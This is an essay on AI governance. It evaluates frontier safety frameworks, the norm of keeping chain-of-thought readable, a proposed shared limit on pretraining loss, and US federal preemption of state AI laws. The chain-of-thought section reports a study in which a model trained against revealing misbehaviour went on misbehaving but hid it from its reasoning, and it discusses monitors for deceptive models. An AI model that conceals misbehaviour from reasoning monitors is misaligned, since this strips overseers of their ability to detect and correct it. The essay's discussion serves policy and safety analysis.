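*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, grades 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework combining the best parts of all 12 would have scored only 52%. The criteria are demanding for such a new practice, but the gap between 35% and 52% suggests that every company could improve a lot just by copying its competitors.

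Neither study tests what a company does when keeping a promise becomes expensive. Smaller lapses are easier to find. Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report on it until about three weeks later.

### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person or another model can check it for signs of bad intent. Developers did not plan this as a safety feature. In the July 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and other researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere urged the industry to preserve this ability. They asked developers to measure how much a model's written reasoning reveals, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and design new models.

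The norm of keeping models' reasoning readable fits the argument for early, low-burden rules unusually well. The reasoning was already readable, so preserving that mainly meant not doing things that would damage it, and readability may be hard to restore once lost. It also helps guard against dangers nobody has described, because an overseer reading a model's reasoning may notice a plan that no test was designed to detect.

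Training directly on a model's written reasoning is the main way to make that reasoning less useful for monitoring. OpenAI researchers had shown this earlier in 2025, when they penalized a model for reasoning that revealed misbehavior. The model largely went on misbehaving, but its reasoning no longer revealed it. When OpenAI released two open-weight models that August, it cited the joint paper and reported that it had put no direct training pressure on their reasoning. Google DeepMind's framework already treated automatic monitoring of written reasoning as a sensible early safeguard against deceptive models. But these are partial adoptions, and outsiders generally have to rely on a company's own account of how it trained a model.

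Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper. Sixteen months later he wrote that people should expect "further degradation in currently dominant forms of alignment auditing", and that models would become more aware of when developers were testing or training them. He gave developing a successor to reasoning monitors as an example of what the industry should achieve before going much further.

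Models' reasoning may therefore become less informative as they improve, even if every company keeps its promise not to train on it. The norm is also easy to follow only while writing in words remains a good way for models to reason. If a design that used no words worked much better, a company that kept its models' reasoning readable would fall behind, and compliance might weaken as it did with robots.txt once the incentives changed.

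### A shared limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki's other proposal concerns how fast the industry builds stronger models. He would track this by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model fresh from pretraining predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

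Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's pretraining loss figures even though they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to these figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The figures may exaggerate the acceleration, because OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small set of text from its own codebase.

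Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities as the loss enters a range of about 0.68 to 0.7. He says he does not know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them. He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that they will not cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

A loss limit is the most direct attempt so far to write a rule against dangers nobody can describe. An ordinary framework has to name a dangerous capability and a test for it, while a loss limit would hold back general improvement whatever it led to. It would also apply to developers that found more efficient ways to train, since their loss would still fall even if they stayed under California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

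Loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, and the bracketed sum in the formula is −600 for both. If one company splits the passage into 800 tokens and the other into 1,000, their losses are 0.75 and 0.60, so a limit of 0.7 would bind only the second company. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this example, but the companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

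On December 4 Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and calling Pachocki's article a valuable contribution. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

First, a loss limit leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined index of capabilities and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

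According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's pretraining loss would probably have blocked GPT-4.5 in early 2025 but allowed GPT-5.2 at the end of that year.

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a company could evade the limit with almost no sacrifice, because some changes to training worsen the measured loss without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the obvious example of a model that could never produce the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that, but it may be unclear whether subtler changes count as cheating.

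Third, if a limit meant to buy time for safety covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and settings in which a model practices) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

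One reply is that companies have strong reasons to pursue reinforcement learning anyway, and it is unclear how much extra effort a loss limit would add. Kaplan would keep the limit but combine it with measures of what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to the dangers people worry about, but harder to measure and easier to dispute.

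Larsen and colleagues also warn that, while a limit was in force, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. Rivals might steal these methods in the meantime, and progress could jump if someone relaxed or broke the limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic has a similar concern. Pachocki also does not say who would judge whether a company had complied.

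Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway because they think the industry could fix an imperfect standard once it existed, though they would prefer a regime that also limited research on better training methods. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest regulating effort instead of results. Companies would log all their computing, publish every two weeks how much went to making models more capable, and let outside auditors check. Dean and Larsen estimate that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. In one illustration, slowing down means cutting the share of computing used to improve capabilities from 66% to 20%.

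These schemes do more than a reporting duty, but they also require more of companies. Companies give up little by publishing a loss curve, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both now done so without any law requiring it. Agreeing to stop at a point on the curve would mean giving up the main thing they compete on.

### Updating or erosion?

There is a good case that the revisions are healthy updates. Policies written in 2023 for models that did not yet exist were bound to contain mistakes, and a framework that never changed would by now be testing for the wrong capabilities. Anthropic publishes its changes and the reasons for them, and both it and OpenAI have added rules as they learned how models fail. The biologists' 1976 guidelines also changed repeatedly and improved as a result.

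But the National Institutes of Health loosened those guidelines as evidence accumulated that the danger was smaller than people had feared. Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had become dangerous when it dropped its commitment to pause, and it cited competition and the absence of regulation as its reasons. Companies have most weakened the promises that could have forced them to stop while a rival carried on.

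Updating seems to better explain the changes to tests, definitions and reporting, while erosion seems to better explain the changes to the commitments to stop. This judgment rests on only a handful of revisions by three companies.

If companies revise their commitments mainly because they are learning, they should loosen those that are far from taking effect about as often as those about to take effect. Researchers could test this by dating every revision, recording whether it tightened or loosened the commitment, and checking how close the company's best model was to the threshold at the time. Some clustering of loosened commitments near thresholds would still be consistent with learning, because a company may notice that a safeguard is impractical only when it has to build it. The reasons companies give would therefore matter too, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification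 when they materially change a framework.

A better test would be a binding limit on every company, set by governments or by the companies themselves. A company that gave up its pause only because rivals would not stop should be willing to restore it once they had to stop too. If it refused for some new reason, competition was probably not the whole explanation. Another test is whether good practices spread between companies, as Amodei argues. He says that when recruits tell other firms they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those firms soon take an interest in it. If he is right, other companies should copy Anthropic's pause on releases within months, though the same mechanism would have spread the opposite lesson in February.

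## Does barring state AI laws keep options open or close them?

A binding limit on every American AI company would probably have to come from Congress. Most proposals for federal AI rules also include preemption, in which federal law overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter. Preemption works like the promises not to regulate the internet, except that Congress makes a promise that the states have to keep.

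### From a ten-year ban to narrower overrides

In 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium to a budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing nearly any law aimed at AI, without replacing those laws with federal rules. State legislators, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*).

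President Trump then tried to get some of the same effect without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and he threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such federal move since. It argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

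In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to adopt a framework that would bar states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, and decide how their own agencies use AI.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. For three years it would have barred any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In exchange, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, as SB 53 already requires, and pay for an audit twice a year by an organization licensed by CAISI. State attorneys general could have requested the audit reports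 and sued companies that broke the rules. The transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The draft was clearly better than the laws it would have replaced in one respect. It counted any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody got hurt, so OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face would probably have qualified. Still, groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

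Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI, but would leave alone subjects that the act does not cover, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

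That month Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill of their own but had not published a text. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, it would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a catastrophe was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*,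 warned that passing a weak law now could forestall a stronger one later. Anthropic said the draft's preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, added that the draft left out some things the company eventually wants in law, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

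House plans in November would instead let states keep stronger laws of their own. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed none of these proposals. Bills that haven't passed die when the current Congress ends in January, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so a federal law will need support from both parties or a majority large enough to override a veto.

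### Who is more likely to fix a bad rule?

Supporters of preemption worry that state AI laws would become hard to replace. A developer generally offers the same model across the whole country, so it would have to satisfy every state's requirements. After spending years building procedures around conflicting rules, companies and state agencies would be reluctant to start again. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, contrasts its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" in a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

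Charlie Bullock opposed the June draft as written, but he makes a stronger case for a federal rule than most of its supporters do. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he points out that Illinois requires audits of frontier developers but gives no agency explicit power to write the details. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors will compete to be lenient. The Commerce Department could set licensing standards and tighten them if auditors were too lenient. He also notes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a very thin safety framework. California can't realistically demand a better one, but under the June draft Commerce could have set a minimum standard.

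Winter and Bullock agree that the federal government should eventually take the lead. But they object to preempting state laws before a federal system exists, because a Congress that seldom legislates would probably leave a broad ban in place for years without adding one. They would let states regulate first, then override the laws that prove needlessly burdensome. They call fears of a burdensome patchwork of state laws almost purely hypothetical, and the evidence so far supports that view, since the transparency requirements in California, New York and Illinois are nearly the same.

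A made-up example illustrates why both sides have a point. Suppose a new danger appears, and Congress and ten state legislatures each have a 10% chance per year of passing a sensible law to address it. If they all decide independently, there is a 27% chance that Congress passes one within three years and a 96% chance that at least one state does. But if foolish laws are equally likely, there is also a 96% chance that at least one state passes a foolish one. Legislatures copy one another, so the real gap between Congress and the states is smaller.

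The answer therefore depends on whether good state laws spread more easily than bad ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, describes the states as laboratories trying different approaches to AI. Other states can see whether an approach works before copying it. But a company may apply one state's rule nationwide before anyone knows whether it works, as furniture makers did with California's flammability standard.

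Whether a federal rule is easier to revise depends on who has the power to revise it. In 2003 Congress passed a law on junk email that overrode most of a stricter California law due to take effect weeks later. Congress has left the federal law largely unchanged since. The June draft gave federal officials wide power to write rules about audits and disclosures, but it put the compute threshold of 10^26 operations in the statute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold, and Congress would have had to pass another law to correct it.

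Later proposals defined coverage differently. According to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, the FRONTIER Act ties coverage to spending on AI research and development, and Anthropic's draft combines a threshold of 10^25 operations with a revenue test. In about four months, Congress considered three ways of deciding which developers to cover, which is a good reason not to freeze any of them nationwide yet.

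Waiting to legislate also has risks. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock thinks that without legislation the government will keep improvising like this, with little legal process. Some of the bills would also restrict federal officials. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, which Winter and Bullock also worry about, but it would leave officials with no alternative if the procedure failed.

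### Was the 2025 moratorium unprecedented?

Winter and Bullock write that it was "totally unprecedented" to override nearly all state laws on a technology before passing any federal law to regulate it. They also make the broader claim that Congress has only ever preempted state regulation of an emerging technology after the federal government had decided how to regulate it.

Mobile phone regulation fits the broader claim. In 1993 Congress barred states from regulating what mobile companies charged or which companies could enter the market. The same law set out how the FCC should treat these companies and let states ask the FCC for permission to keep regulating rates.

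The Internet Tax Freedom Act is a counterexample to the broader claim. In 1998 it banned new state taxes on internet access without putting a federal tax in their place. Congress overrode the states because it had not yet settled on a policy, and it left the question for a commission to study.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act is a much weaker precedent for the AI moratorium itself. The act left existing taxes on internet access in place, and states could still pass internet laws about fraud, privacy or gambling. The AI moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws already on their books and covered almost everything they might want to do about AI. Section 230 also overrode state laws early, but it gave courts a rule to apply in their place.

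Winter and Bullock could reply that Congress did decide in 1998, since barring taxes is itself a tax policy. They accept preemption where the federal government has deliberately chosen not to regulate, citing airline deregulation in 1978. But a supporter of the 2025 moratorium could say that the government had made the same choice about AI, and then almost no override would count as premature. Winter and Bullock's narrower claim is easier to defend, because neither the tax ban nor Section 230 came close to covering nearly all state laws on a technology.

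### How far "development" reaches

A document from Trahan's office listed the state laws that the June draft would affect, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They included California's requirement to summarize training data, part of a California law on watermarks, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft still left states free to regulate how people use AI after its release.

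Bullock thinks courts would go further. He cites a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court found that the sales ban was in effect such a rule. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots and children might be struck down if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. He also expects that the draft would have overridden parts of a Texas law against building AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material.

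A narrower scope helps only if people can tell which state laws it covers. A state legislature that can't tell whether a bill is lawful may drop it, and a state that passes it anyway may spend years in court. Bullock recommends overriding state laws only where a federal rule covers the same subject, such as replacing state incident reporting with federal incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to this than the June draft did.

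Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the June draft would turn a floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. If federal law set only a minimum, as federal health privacy rules do, states could still pass stricter laws. But companies would not get the single standard they want, and the strictest state would often set the rule for everyone.

The Clean Air Act contains a compromise that AI legislators could copy. California can ask the federal government for permission to set stricter standards for new cars, and other states can adopt either those or the federal standards. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules. But in 2025 Congress passed resolutions canceling three of California's permissions, so states can't count on keeping an exception that depends on federal approval.

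### Would three years mean three years?

An expiry date improves an override, because the states would get their power back if Congress did nothing.

Temporary overrides have often not ended, though. Congress kept renewing its three-year ban on internet access taxes for more than 17 years and then made it permanent. Credit reporting is a closer match for the June draft, because there Congress combined an override with federal duties. In 1996 it barred states from adding their own rules on several aspects of credit reporting until the start of 2004. In December 2003 it made the bar permanent, in the same law that gave Americans the right to free annual credit reports.

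No single state could block Congress from renewing a bar on state AI laws, whereas any WTO member could block renewal of the customs moratorium. Forty-one senators can usually block an ordinary bill, but legislators can attach the renewal to a spending bill that hardly anyone wants to defeat, as they did with the tax ban.

The June draft would have made renewal even more likely, because the override and the federal audits would have expired on the same day. Senators who wanted to keep the audits would have had to bargain with those who wanted to keep the override. The bargaining might have produced a better law, as it did for people who wanted free credit reports, but it probably would not have returned power to the states.

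An override like the one in the June draft would probably be renewed at least once, though AI may not follow this pattern. Few voters cared about taxes on internet access, whereas the 2025 moratorium provoked enough opposition to lose 99 to 1. A serious AI accident during the three years would also make a ban on state action harder to renew. And the pattern rests on only two American cases, which may not be typical.

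Three years could also be too long even if the ban ended on time. Bullock is less worried about the laws states already have than about those they would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. A three-year ban that became law in mid-2027 would end in mid-2030. The Texas legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years, so without a special session it could not respond until 2031.

The June draft's override would also have taken effect immediately, which was too early. The Commerce Department would have had 60 days to set up the new CAISI and three more months to appoint a director, and CAISI would then have had to license auditors. That time would have come out of the three years of audits. A sunrise clause could fix this by keeping each state law in force until the federal rule replacing it was working.
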